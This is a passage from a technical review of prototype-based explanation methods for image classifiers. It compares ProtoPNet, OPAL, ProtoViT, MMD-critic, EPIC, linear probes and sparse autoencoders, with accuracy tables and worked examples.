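| Red-cockaded | 2.452 × 1.046 = 2.565 | 2.125 × 1.091 = 2.318 | 1.945 × 1.069 = 2.079 | 16.886 |

The correct species scores 15.85 points higher than the wrong one, which the softmax converts to odds of more than seven million to one. A total means little by itself, since the wrong species also scores nearly 17 points.

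The three matches for the correct species add up to 16.9 points, only about half of its total. A user who looks only at the three best matches therefore sees a true but incomplete explanation. The full explanation consists of ten comparisons for each species she wants to compare, plus any remaining weights between species.

### Training and projection

ProtoPNet's training has three stages. The first trains the convolutional layers and the part prototypes together while the last layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 from each part prototype to its own species and −0.5 to all others. Two extra loss terms shape the patch vectors. One decreases as each image's closest patch gets nearer to a part prototype of its own species, and the other decreases as the image's patches get farther from the part prototypes of other species.

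The second stage, projection, replaces each part prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its species. Each part prototype is then the vector of a real patch, and Chen and colleagues can show that patch to a user.

Projection moves the part prototypes, so it could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it doesn't if the moves are small enough and the top class leads by at least

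$$2m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

where $m'$ is the number of part prototypes per class and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, limits how far they may move. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, so with ten part prototypes the lead has to exceed 13.9 points. Even the confident woodpecker prediction clears this by only about two points at best. The theorem covers the worst case and also assumes simplified weights in the last layer, so measured accuracy after projection is the more useful check.

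The third stage trains only the last layer. A penalty pushes the weights between each species' prototypes and the other species' scores towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a cardinal".

The finished networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary versions of the same six convolutional networks, and the two built on VGG networks were more accurate than their ordinary versions. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but gave users three times as many comparisons to inspect.

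### Trees, sparse scores and vision transformers

Later networks were designed to give shorter explanations or use more recognisable parts. ProtoTree arranges part prototypes in a decision tree, so an image passes through a short sequence of comparisons instead of thousands. PIP-Net first learns, without class labels, which patches show the same kind of part, and then scores classes with a layer whose weights are mostly zero.

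Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to vision transformers in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*. In their network, ProtoViT, a part prototype consists of several smaller vectors, each matched to one image token by cosine similarity. The network pairs the closest vector and token, removes both from the search and continues among neighbouring tokens until every vector is matched. A part prototype can therefore follow the shape of a wing, whereas ProtoPNet would use a fixed rectangle. The network also learns which of the smaller vectors to drop. If three of four remain, it multiplies their summed similarity by 4/3 so that scores stay comparable between part prototypes of different sizes.

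ProtoViT subtracts the class token from every image token before matching. The class token summarises the whole image, so a match on a wing also depends on the rest of the image. Accuracy dropped substantially when Ma and colleagues left the class token out.

They kept ProtoPNet's projection step, which some other vision transformers with part prototypes had skipped because it lowered accuracy. They argue that without it, a part prototype is an arbitrary vector with no clear meaning, and that showing the nearest patches wouldn't fix this, because even the nearest patch can be far from the prototype. They also think the class token shouldn't be compared with part prototypes, because it is hard to visualise.

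Both objections apply to class prototypes. A row of the classification head isn't the vector of any real image, and a standard vision transformer compares it with the class token. But the row still has a definite role, because its effect on the class score follows exactly from the weights for every possible final vector. This explains how the last step separates leopards from jaguars, but not which visible features of the leopard mattered.

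### OPAL fixes the part prototypes in advance

In ProtoPNet, the part prototypes and the patch vectors both change during training, so each has to keep adjusting to the other. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by never training the part prototypes. Each one is a coordinate axis of the output space, a vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so each part prototype is by construction the same thing as an output channel.

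With five part prototypes for each of 200 bird species, OPAL has 1,000 channels. It scores an image in five steps:

1. A learned linear map turns each patch vector into 1,000 numbers, one per channel.
2. A softmax across the channels makes the numbers at each location add up to one, so the channels compete for every location.
3. Each channel keeps its highest value over all locations, and that location becomes its visual evidence.
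4. The network scales the list of 1,000 values to a vector $z$ of length one.
5. It compares $z$ with a fixed anchor $a_c$ for each class, which has the value $1/\sqrt5$ in the class's five channels and zero in all others. The logit is minus the distance between the two.

Since $z$ and $a_c$ both have length one,

$$\lVert z-a_c\rVert^2 = 2-2\,z\cdot a_c = 2-\frac{2}{\sqrt5}\sum_{k\in B_c} z_k$$

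where $B_c$ is the set of the five channels. The winning class is simply the one whose channels have the largest sum.

Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, with two channels each. At one location the cat channels have the values 0.8 and 0.1, and both dog channels have 0.05. At another, the cat channels have 0.1 and 0.7, and both dog channels have 0.1. Each channel's highest value is then 0.8 and 0.7 for cat, and 0.1 and 0.1 for dog. These add up to 1.5 for cat and 0.2 for dog before scaling, so the network predicts cat. The explanation consists of the two locations where the cat channels peaked.

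The choice of axes is not entirely arbitrary. All the channel values are positive, and two vectors without negative entries can be at right angles only if no position is non-zero in both. If there are as many part prototypes as dimensions, and all are at right angles to each other, each one has to lie along an axis.

OPAL fixes what each channel adds (its value) and learns only what makes it fire (its key), whereas training sets both for each neuron in a vision transformer. Before training, every OPAL channel already has a cosine of 0.45 with its own class's anchor and exactly zero with the other classes' anchors, so high alignment is not evidence that a channel has learned anything about its class. Whether a cardinal channel responds to the bird's crest or to the branch it sits on depends on the learned map and the convolutional layers below it.

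The anchor also discourages the network from relying on a single mark, because the cosine between $z$ and the anchor is 0.45 if all of $z$ is in one of the five channels and 1 if $z$ is spread evenly over them. But a species may not have five distinctive parts. When Carretero and colleagues used ten channels per class, a few of the channels ended up responding to background regions.

Users also can't treat OPAL's probabilities as the network's confidence. Distances between $z$ and the anchors can't exceed $\sqrt2$, so with 200 classes, the published formula gives the correct class a probability of only about 2% even for a perfect match. The ranking of the classes is still meaningful.

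### Accuracy without a separate explanation

Carretero and colleagues compared OPAL with an ordinary convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, and with eight interpretable models. These include TesNet, which gives each class its own subspace, and LucidPPN, which separates colour from shape and relies on another model to find parts. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for five datasets.

| Model | Birds | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
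|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 86.1 | 80.9 | 77.4 | 92.1 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2 | 86.6 | 75.0 | 58.9 | 17.5 |
| TesNet | 84.6 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| LucidPPN | 81.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 79.5 | 95.0 |
| OPAL | 85.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 86.9 | 96.1 |

OPAL beats its ordinary counterpart on all five datasets, by 1.56 points on average. The comparison with the other interpretable models is less fair because some of their scores come from earlier papers. For example, ProtoPNet's 79.2% on birds matches the figure that Chen and colleagues reported with ResNet-34, an older convolutional network.

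Across nine convolutional networks and five datasets, OPAL matched or improved on the ordinary version in 39 of 45 cases, with an average gain of 2.94 points. Some of this gain may come from weak baselines. The ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 72.6% on cropped bird photographs, while the smaller ResNet-34 of Chen and colleagues reached 82.3%. The largest ConvNeXt also did worse than the smallest on birds and cars, which suggests that the shared training recipe didn't suit every ordinary network. On ImageNet, OPAL scored slightly lower than the ordinary version, at 76.1% against 76.7%.

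These results are good evidence that restricting a network to this kind of explanation doesn't reduce its accuracy much, but weaker evidence that the restriction itself improves accuracy. OPAL exists only for convolutional networks so far, and a version for vision transformers would need a new way for tokens to compete.

### Two kinds of prototype side by side

| | Class prototypes in an ordinary vision transformer | ProtoPNet | OPAL |
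|---|---|---|---|
| What is the prototype? | A learned row of the classification head | The vector of a training patch | A fixed coordinate axis |
| Can a user see it as a patch? | No | Yes, the patch it came from | Only through patches that activate its channel |
| How many per class? | One | Ten | Five |
| Does it need special training? | No | Yes, in three stages | Yes, in one stage |
| Which step is exact? | From the final class token to the logits | From the patch vectors to the logits | From the patch vectors to the logits |

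The need for special training matters most to someone who wants to understand a network already in use. Training a new ProtoPNet can't reveal why the old network classified a picture as a leopard. Some methods, however, extract part prototypes from a frozen classifier.

Whether an explanation is the computation itself depends on how far back it goes. Chen and colleagues criticise prototypes found by searching for whatever activates a filter most, because these prototypes take no part in the calculation. The criticism applies to the example images that researchers attach to neurons, and arguably to the example patches that illustrate OPAL's axes, but not to head rows or value vectors, which are weights the network uses.

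*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field's open problems, gives three reasons why ProtoPNet counts as inherently interpretable. Its last layer is a simple linear model, its decisions depend only on the part prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the network has learned, and most of the criticism concerns it.

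### Matches that people cannot see

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) argues that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if the network treats two patches as similar exactly when a person would. It tests both directions of this condition with ProtoPNets trained on the bird photographs.

In the first experiment, they chose a part prototype that matched a sensible place, such as a bird's head. They then changed the pixels by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, to lower the similarity at that place and raise it somewhere else. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before. The picture looked the same to a person, and the network still named the right species.

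Hoffmann and colleagues used such noise to try to move the five strongest matches in each of 200 correctly classified images, and counted a success if at least one moved. They succeeded for 99.5% of images with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training on perturbed images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary images from 75.8% to 56.3% for the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the ResNet-34.

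Targeted noise can mislead almost any neural network, so this experiment mainly shows that part prototypes offer no special protection. The second experiment is more worrying because nobody has to attack the network. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, which leaves faint traces that people hardly notice. Such a difference between species could arise by accident if a dataset combined photographs from several sources.

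The three networks reached 80% to 82% accuracy on test images with the same compression pattern, but only 45% to 50% on the original test images. The similarity scores of the best-matching part prototypes also dropped sharply without the compression. The networks evidently used compression traces to recognise species, but their explanations showed only pairs of similar-looking bird parts, so a user would have had no reason to suspect that the file format mattered.

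Compressing random training images from all species largely solved this problem. Accuracy on the original images rose to between 76% and 78%, within two points of networks trained without compression, and the similarity scores became steadier. Hoffmann and colleagues say that such countermeasures reduce accuracy, but this one reduced it only slightly. It is harder to know in advance which hidden trace to remove.

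A patch can mislead even without such traces, because it doesn't show whether its colour, texture or shape produced the match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a method that explains ProtoPNet's part prototypes after training. Because the prototypes need this further explanation, they are less transparent than the phrase "this looks like that" suggests.

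Class prototypes have the same weakness, but it is harder to see. If most leopard photographs in a dataset were strongly compressed, the leopard row could point partly along a direction that encodes compression, and neurons that add this direction would count as aligned. A list of these neurons wouldn't suggest a false visual resemblance, but it wouldn't reveal the compression either. Repeating the JPEG experiment on a vision transformer would show whether its aligned neurons respond to compression artifacts.

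### Where the evidence is in the image

ProtoPNet marks each match with a box. Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the image, then draw the box around the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. The box therefore covers at least 5% of the image, however small the feature that mattered.

More importantly, the convolutional layers mix information across neighbouring regions before the network compares patches, so a vector near the bird's head can depend on pixels well outside the box. OPAL takes each channel's value from a single location, which Carretero and colleagues call the exact evidence for it, but the vector at that location can also depend on pixels elsewhere. One could test this by replacing everything outside the box and measuring how much of the similarity remains.

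Image tokens in an ordinary vision transformer need the same caution, since background tokens can carry class information from the object.

The bird dataset labels body parts, which allows a more direct check. Consistency measures whether a part prototype keeps matching the same body part across test images of its class, and stability measures whether it still does so after random noise is added. Higher scores are better, and the figures are taken from Carretero and colleagues.

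| Model | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |

PIP-Net, LucidPPN and OPAL score higher than ProtoPNet on both consistency and stability, while ProtoTree scores lower on both. But a consistency of about 50 means that many part prototypes don't reliably match one body part. The stability score tests random noise, which is much milder than the noise Hoffmann and colleagues designed, so a high score doesn't mean a model would resist their attack. Neither score measures whether a person who sees the explanation can predict what the network will do.

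Accuracy can't replace these checks. When Carretero and colleagues removed the competition between channels, the five channels of a class mostly peaked at the same location. On a scale where 0% means five different locations and 100% means a single one, the average rose from at most 5% to between 72% and 94%, depending on the dataset. Yet accuracy rose slightly on the pets and dogs datasets, so choosing a model by accuracy there would have meant picking the one with more repetitive explanations.

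### A zero that counts against zero

A prototype can also look like one class and support another. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) examines whether a 1 can look like a 0. Its networks use whole-image prototypes, each representing a complete handwritten digit, and a decoder turns each prototype into a picture. A network with four such prototypes distinguished zeros from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy.

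One of the four prototypes decoded to a clear zero, but when its last-layer weights were converted into shares, 66% went to the class "others". The twelve test images closest to this prototype were all zeros, and the network classified them all correctly.

This is possible partly because the last layer multiplies distances, not similarities, by its weights. An image exactly at the prototype has zero distance to it, so that prototype adds nothing to either class's score and the prediction depends on the other three. A unit's most obvious association doesn't explain its contribution, as with neurons that raise the probability of "cat" by lowering that of "dog".

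In a related experiment with all ten digits, the network did about as well with random prototypes that stayed fixed during training, and these also decoded to sharp digits because the rest of the network had adapted to them. OPAL relies on the same flexibility when it uses coordinate axes as prototypes. In both cases, the layers that produce the vectors encode what a class looks like, and the prototypes only provide fixed targets for those layers.

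ProtoPNet partly protects against a prototype that supports the wrong class. It assigns each part prototype to a class before training, starts with a positive weight for that class and copies the vector from one of the class's own images. In the woodpecker example, the final weights were still positive, between 1.05 and 1.18. OPAL rules out the mismatch in its last step, where each channel has a positive weight for its own class and zero weight for every other. In both designs, a part prototype can still match the background.

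An ordinary vision transformer has no such safeguard, so researchers have to check the images that activate a neuron against its prototype alignment.

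## How do other prototype explanations of trained networks compare?

Several other methods explain a trained network through prototypes without changing its predictions. Their prototypes are typical images, synthetic pictures or object parts, which are easier for people to understand than a list of aligned neurons. But most of these methods don't identify the neurons that raise a class's score. The main exception scores neurons by their effect on the output, regardless of the direction of their value vectors.

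### Typical and atypical training images

The simplest prototype is a real image that represents many others. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) introduced MMD-critic in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. The method selects such images, along with "criticisms", which are images that the prototypes represent badly.

The method needs a kernel $k$, a function that gives a high number for two similar images. It compares $m$ prototypes $p$ with all $n$ images $x$ using the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

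$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(p_i,p_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(p_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term penalises prototypes that resemble each other, the second rewards prototypes that resemble the data, and the third is constant. MMD-critic starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the image that lowers the total most.

Suppose 100 photographs show 45 leopards on grass, 45 in trees and 10 in snow. Let the kernel be 1 for two photographs with the same setting and 0 otherwise. With two prototypes, the search picks one grass photograph and one tree photograph. A grass photograph then has an average similarity of 0.45 to the data and 0.50 to the prototypes, a difference of −0.05. For a snow photograph, the difference is 0.10 − 0 = 0.10. Criticisms are the images with the largest absolute difference, so the method picks a snow photograph. An extra term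 keeps the criticisms from all looking alike.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a pilot study with three people, who answered 21 questions each. The participants assigned new images to one of two groups after seeing either all the images in each group, only the prototypes, the prototypes with criticisms, or a few random images. They were most accurate with prototypes and criticisms, according to *SAMOSA* (2025), but three participants are too few for a firm conclusion.

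MMD-critic describes a dataset, and a network may use only some of the features that are typical of it. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) shows criticisms for the plane class, many of which have white backgrounds, and infers that the sky is important for that class. Most of the plane photographs in the dataset probably do show sky, but a network could still recognise planes by their wings.

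For ImageNet, Kim and colleagues computed the kernel from a network's internal vectors, so their selection depended on which images had similar vectors in that network. The method still ignores the classification head, so two networks with the same final vectors but different heads would get the same prototypes, even if they classified every image differently.

### Typical ways of reaching a prediction

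Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, tied typical cases more closely to the network's decisions. For each training image of a class, they estimated how much every neuron in one layer contributed to the class's logit, then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to these lists of relevance scores. The centre of each Gaussian is a prototype, representing one typical way the network reaches the prediction. Users see the training image closest to that centre.

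A new prediction can differ from its nearest prototype in how relevant specific neurons are. For one photograph of a flamingo, neurons that respond to water were more relevant than usual, and neurons that respond to red were less relevant.

This method is closely related to the logit contribution. One of the relevance scores that Dreyer and colleagues tested multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the logit. For the class token in the last MLP layer of a vision transformer, leaving LayerNorm aside, that gives

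$$a_j\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_j} = a_j\,(e_c\cdot v_j)$$

A researcher could therefore cluster leopard images by how much each neuron contributes to the leopard logit, then check whether the network relies on different aligned neurons for different kinds of leopard image. Dreyer and colleagues tested only convolutional networks.

Their results show why activations alone are a poor basis for prototypes. One test measured how well the prototypes separated images of known animal classes from images of related classes. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, prototypes based on relevance scored 70.9 in VGG-16, and those based on maximum activations scored 54.3. Another test removed the neurons that mattered most to a prototype and measured how far the class's logit fell. The advantage there was much smaller, with scores of 12.2 for relevance and 11.9 for maximum activations.

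The prototypes also help detect images from unrelated datasets. In networks trained on birds, the average detection score was 98.0, compared with 92.0 for a standard method that uses softmax probabilities. For networks trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a different existing method did slightly better.

A typical prediction can still rest on the wrong evidence. The most relevant feature for ImageNet's "carton" prototype was a grey Chinese watermark that covered entire images. This method would rate a new picture with the watermark as typical, so someone has to inspect the prototypes before using them as a standard. Estimating the Gaussians also becomes unstable when a class has few images.

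### Pictures optimised for a class score

Instead of choosing an existing image, one can generate a picture that the network scores highly. In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman did this by fixing a convolutional network's weights and adjusting the pixels of an image $I$ to maximise

$$z_c(I) - \lambda\lVert I\rVert^2$$

The penalty stops the pixel values from growing without limit. If the classifier were a single linear layer applied to pixels, the best image would be $e_c/(2\lambda)$, a picture of the head row. In a deep network, the best image depends on all the layers, and many different images can reach a high score.

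They maximised the logit instead of the probability because an optimiser can also raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes. The pictures for classes such as "dalmatian" and "goose" contained recognisable fragments of the animals.

Such synthetic images are less informative than real photographs, at least for units inside a network. In a 2020 experiment by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, people chose which of two images would activate a unit more strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images for the unit and 92% after seeing photographs that activate it strongly.

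A more basic concern is that the network may process synthetic images differently from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes*, a 2023 paper by Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, describes networks modified so that optimised pictures show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the units respond to natural images. They also found that unmodified networks process optimised pictures very differently from natural ones. An optimised leopard picture therefore shows what can raise the leopard score, but other features may raise it in a photograph. For a vision transformer, a simple check would be whether the picture activates the same aligned neurons as photographs of leopards do.

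### Splitting a head row into parts

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, start from the head row itself and divide it into part prototypes:

$$e_c = \tilde p_1 + \tilde p_2 + \dots + \tilde p_k$$

The logit then divides in the same way in a network that averages its final vectors over all image positions. Each part prototype also produces a map of where in the image its points come from.

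To find the parts, Tan and colleagues collect the vectors at every position in the images of a class and apply non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates each vector as a sum of a few shared components, using no negative numbers. Because the components can't cancel each other, they often correspond to visible parts such as a bird's head, belly and wing. Tan and colleagues then scale the components so that their sum is as close as possible to the head row. They distribute the remaining difference among the parts so that each part's map changes as little as possible.

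Much of the classification accuracy comes from that last step, adding the missing remainder. With three parts per class in a ResNet-34, the scaled components alone classified only 16.4% of ImageNet images correctly. Adding the remainder raised accuracy to 75.1%, the same as for the original network. In a vision transformer that averaged its tokens, it raised accuracy from 50.8% to 76.3%.

The final accuracy isn't evidence that the parts explain the predictions, since any vectors, even random ones, give the same logits if they add up to the head row. The initial accuracy is more informative. Matrix factorisation describes what the images of a class contain, but the row has to separate that class from other classes. The remainder may therefore hold much of the contrast between, say, a leopard and a jaguar, while the user sees only a map of the animal's head.

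On the bird photographs with labelled body parts, 62.3% of the refined part prototypes consistently matched the same body part with a ResNet-34, compared with 53.3% for the best of six earlier part-prototype networks. This supports the claim about where the parts are. To find out what they contribute, one could split each part's share of leopard's lead over jaguar into points from the original component and points from the remainder.

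The division also depends on the arbitrary vector that all head rows can share. Centring the rows first would keep this vector out of the parts.

### Changing the channels without changing the predictions

A similar freedom makes EPIC possible. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, multiply the network's final vectors by an invertible matrix $U$ and the head by its inverse:

$$A x = (A U^{-1})(U x)$$

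where $A$ is the head. The logits stay the same, but the entries of the vector, called channels, are now new mixtures of the old ones. EPIC trains only $U$, with the aim of making each channel "pure". This means that at the position where a channel is strongest, the other channels should be close to zero. A user then sees the channels that contribute most to the predicted class, each illustrated by five training images that activate it strongly.

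For example, suppose the vector at one position is (3, 4) and the head row is (1, 2). The two channels contribute 3 and 8 to a logit of 11. A rotation can turn the vector into (5, 0) and the row into (2.2, 0.4). The logit is still 11, but all of it now comes from the first channel. The network has not changed, so the explanation is simpler partly because the axes were chosen to make it so. Purity also doesn't guarantee that the images for a channel have anything visible in common.

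EPIC keeps the original network's accuracy, 80.8% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. InfoDisent, an earlier method that replaces the head of a pre-trained network, reached 67.8%.

The explanations helped users only a little. In one study, 60 people per dataset saw explanations for the network's two highest-scoring classes and had to say which class the network had chosen. They were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on birds, compared with 50% for guessing. In the same comparison on birds, users were right 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, which is not significantly better than guessing, and 67.9% with LucidPPN.

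In a second study, people judged whether a prediction was correct. On ImageNet, they recognised 63.7% of the correct predictions but only 44.7% of the wrong ones. On birds, they recognised 29.4% of the wrong ones. Explanations made of plausible matches seem to make people trust the network even when it is wrong.

EPIC requires a network that averages its final vectors and has a single-layer head, so it doesn't directly apply to a vision transformer with a class token. Its channels aren't MLP neurons, and a channel's content can come from any earlier layer.

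Carretero and colleagues object that methods like these two can't improve on the features the frozen network has already learned. This is a limitation for someone who wants a more interpretable classifier, but less of a problem for someone explaining an existing one, because an accurate explanation should show when the network's features are confusing.

### What linear probes find

A linear probe learns a new weight vector for each class instead of using the network's own weights. The probes that Vilas and colleagues trained on ViT-B/32 outperformed the classification head in some inner layers, but their scores didn't significantly predict which image tokens the network relied on.

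The test removed tokens gradually, once starting with the lowest scores and once with the highest. If the scores identify the important tokens, accuracy should stay high in the first case and fall quickly in the second.

Scores based on the network's own head predicted which tokens mattered. The area under the accuracy curve was 83.63% when tokens were removed from least to most important and 41.28% in the reverse order. An established explanation method did slightly better in both tests, with 84.54% and 39.29%. The network kept its accuracy even without the 60% of tokens that the head-based method ranked lowest.

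However, the two methods differed in more than their directions. The probe scores measured how clearly a token contained the class. The head-based scores measured how much the class token would move towards the correct class if it paid more attention to a token, summed over all blocks and attention heads. Leaving aside normalisation and the MLP layer, the score of image token $i$ in one attention head is

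$$\Big(e_y - \sum_c p_c\, e_c\Big)\cdot W x_i$$

where $W$ is the matrix that the attention head applies to each token. The bracket is the same contrast between the correct class and its rivals that appears in the training step for value vectors.

A token may contain the class clearly but pass on little of it, because $W$ removes the relevant direction. The probes may therefore have failed because of how Vilas and colleagues ranked the tokens, rather than because they learned the wrong directions. Ranking tokens by the head's plain class identifiability, or computing the gradient with a probe in place of the head, would distinguish these explanations. The experiment is good evidence that a network needn't use everything a probe can decode, but it doesn't show that head rows are better directions than probes for inner layers.

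### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find directions only for classes that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder learns directions without labels. It is a small extra network that takes an internal vector $x$, passes it through a much wider layer, and tries to reconstruct it:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations:

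$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The penalty keeps most units at zero for any given vector. If the network stores many features in overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, each unit will ideally pick out one feature.

The units resemble MLP neurons. The input weights $w_i$ act like a key and the direction $d_i$ like a value, so one can compare $d_i$ with class prototypes too. For an autoencoder trained on the vector that enters the head, the logit splits into

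$$e_c\cdot x = e_c\cdot b + \sum_i f_i\,(e_c\cdot d_i) + e_c\cdot(x-\hat x)$$

The last term is the part of the logit that the autoencoder misses. It can matter even when the reconstruction looks good, because training penalizes errors equally in all directions. A small error along the difference between the leopard and jaguar rows could change the prediction.

Unlike neurons, the units aren't part of the original network. Several neurons, attention heads and earlier layers may together produce one direction $d_i$, so finding a "leopard" unit doesn't reveal which neurons produce its direction.

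It is also unclear whether the extra training makes autoencoder units much more interpretable than neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compared the two in language models, using ordinary MLP neurons, and found them about equally interpretable, with autoencoders slightly ahead on some measures. This supports looking at neurons first, although the result may not hold for vision transformers.

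Autoencoders trained on similar data can also learn very different sets of directions, as Fel, Lubana and colleagues report in *Archetypal SAE*, a 2025 paper on vision models. They made the directions more stable by requiring each one to be a weighted average of real data points, which brings it closer to a prototype in the everyday sense.

### Directions or regions?

Probes, autoencoders and prototype alignment all treat a concept as a direction, so a vector that extends further along the leopard direction counts as more leopard-like. A concept could instead be a region around typical points, in which case a vector too far from those points in any direction would fall outside the concept.

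For the final choice between classes, the two views can be equivalent. Choosing the nearest class centroid gives the same answer as a linear head with suitable constants:

$$\arg\min_c \lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \arg\max_c\Big(\mu_c\cdot x - \tfrac12\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2\Big)$$

The views differ on how typical an image is. If the cat centroid is (1, 0), the vector (10, 0) scores ten times as high as the centroid but is far from any ordinary cat. Dreyer and colleagues can therefore use regions to detect unusual images even when their logits are high. LayerNorm reduces the difference in a vision transformer because it gives the final vectors nearly the same length before applying its learned weights.

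The question is harder in earlier layers. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) define a concept as a possibly curved surface in the space of internal vectors. They took vectors from four vision transformers trained in different ways, compressed them from 768 dimensions to at most 50, and looked for dense clusters. They then gave each vector a degree of membership in every cluster. When tested as a way to compare networks, this definition of a concept did better than the linear alternatives.

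That result supports using regions to describe how a layer groups its vectors. It doesn't show that later layers use these regions, and the degrees of membership don't add up to a logit. The compression also doesn't fully preserve the density of the vectors, which affects the clusters.

*Into the Rabbit Hull*, a 2025 paper by Fel, Wang and colleagues, proposes a mechanism that would produce regions. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 units on DINOv2 and found patterns that didn't fit a set of sparse, independent directions. They propose that each token is a sum of several mixtures, for example one of animals, one of colours and one of textures. The archetypes of each mixture are the pure cases at its corners, such as "rabbit" or "brown".

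Attention naturally produces such mixtures. The weights in an attention head are positive and add up to one, so its output always lies between the vectors it averages. A concept then gets stronger as the output moves closer to an archetype, and is strongest at the archetype itself. This argument doesn't extend to MLP neurons, because their activations have no fixed total. A neuron can add any amount of its value vector, which fits better with concepts being directions.

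Avidan and colleagues' results for DINOv3 give some support to both views. Centroids classify images well, as the region view would suggest. But the images of a class are widely scattered and usually vary most along the direction of their own centroid, as expected if a class direction could be present in different amounts.

A steering experiment could test the two views more directly by adding increasing multiples of a leopard direction to the tokens in a middle layer. If the concept is a direction, the leopard logit should keep rising relative to the other class logits until normalisation levels it off. If the concept is a region, the leopard logit's lead should peak and then shrink as the tokens move beyond those of typical leopard images.

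### The approaches side by side

In the table, extra training means training a network, a classifier or a matrix. Clustering, matrix factorisation and the optimisation of pixels don't count.

| Approach | What is the prototype? | Extra training? | Does it name neurons? | What does it explain? | How have researchers tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-vector alignment | A row of the classification head | No | Yes | Which neurons can add a class's direction | Comparison with random weights, and of correct with wrong predictions |
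| Part-prototype networks | A patch vector or a fixed axis | Yes, the whole network | Only their own part units | How matching regions add up to a class score | Accuracy, body-part labels, altered images, user studies |
| MMD-critic | A typical training image | No | No | What the data look like | Nearest-prototype classification, a pilot study with three people |
| Prototypical concept-based explanations | The centre of a cluster of relevance scores | No | Yes | Whether the network reached a prediction in a usual way | Detection of unusual images, removal of neurons |
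| Synthesised images | An optimised picture | No | Only if optimised for a neuron | What can raise a score | User studies, comparison with natural images |
| Split head rows | Vectors that add up to a head row | No | No | How image regions add up to a logit | Body-part labels, added noise |
| EPIC | Training images for a new channel | Yes, one matrix | No | Which channels contribute most to a class | User studies, accuracy |
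| Linear probes | A new classifier's weight vector | Yes, for each layer | No | Where class information is available | Accuracy, removal of image tokens |
| Sparse autoencoders | A learned direction | Yes | Not directly | Which features a vector contains | Reconstruction, ratings of interpretability |
| Concept regions | A cluster of internal vectors | No | No | How a layer groups its vectors | Quality of clusters, comparison of networks |
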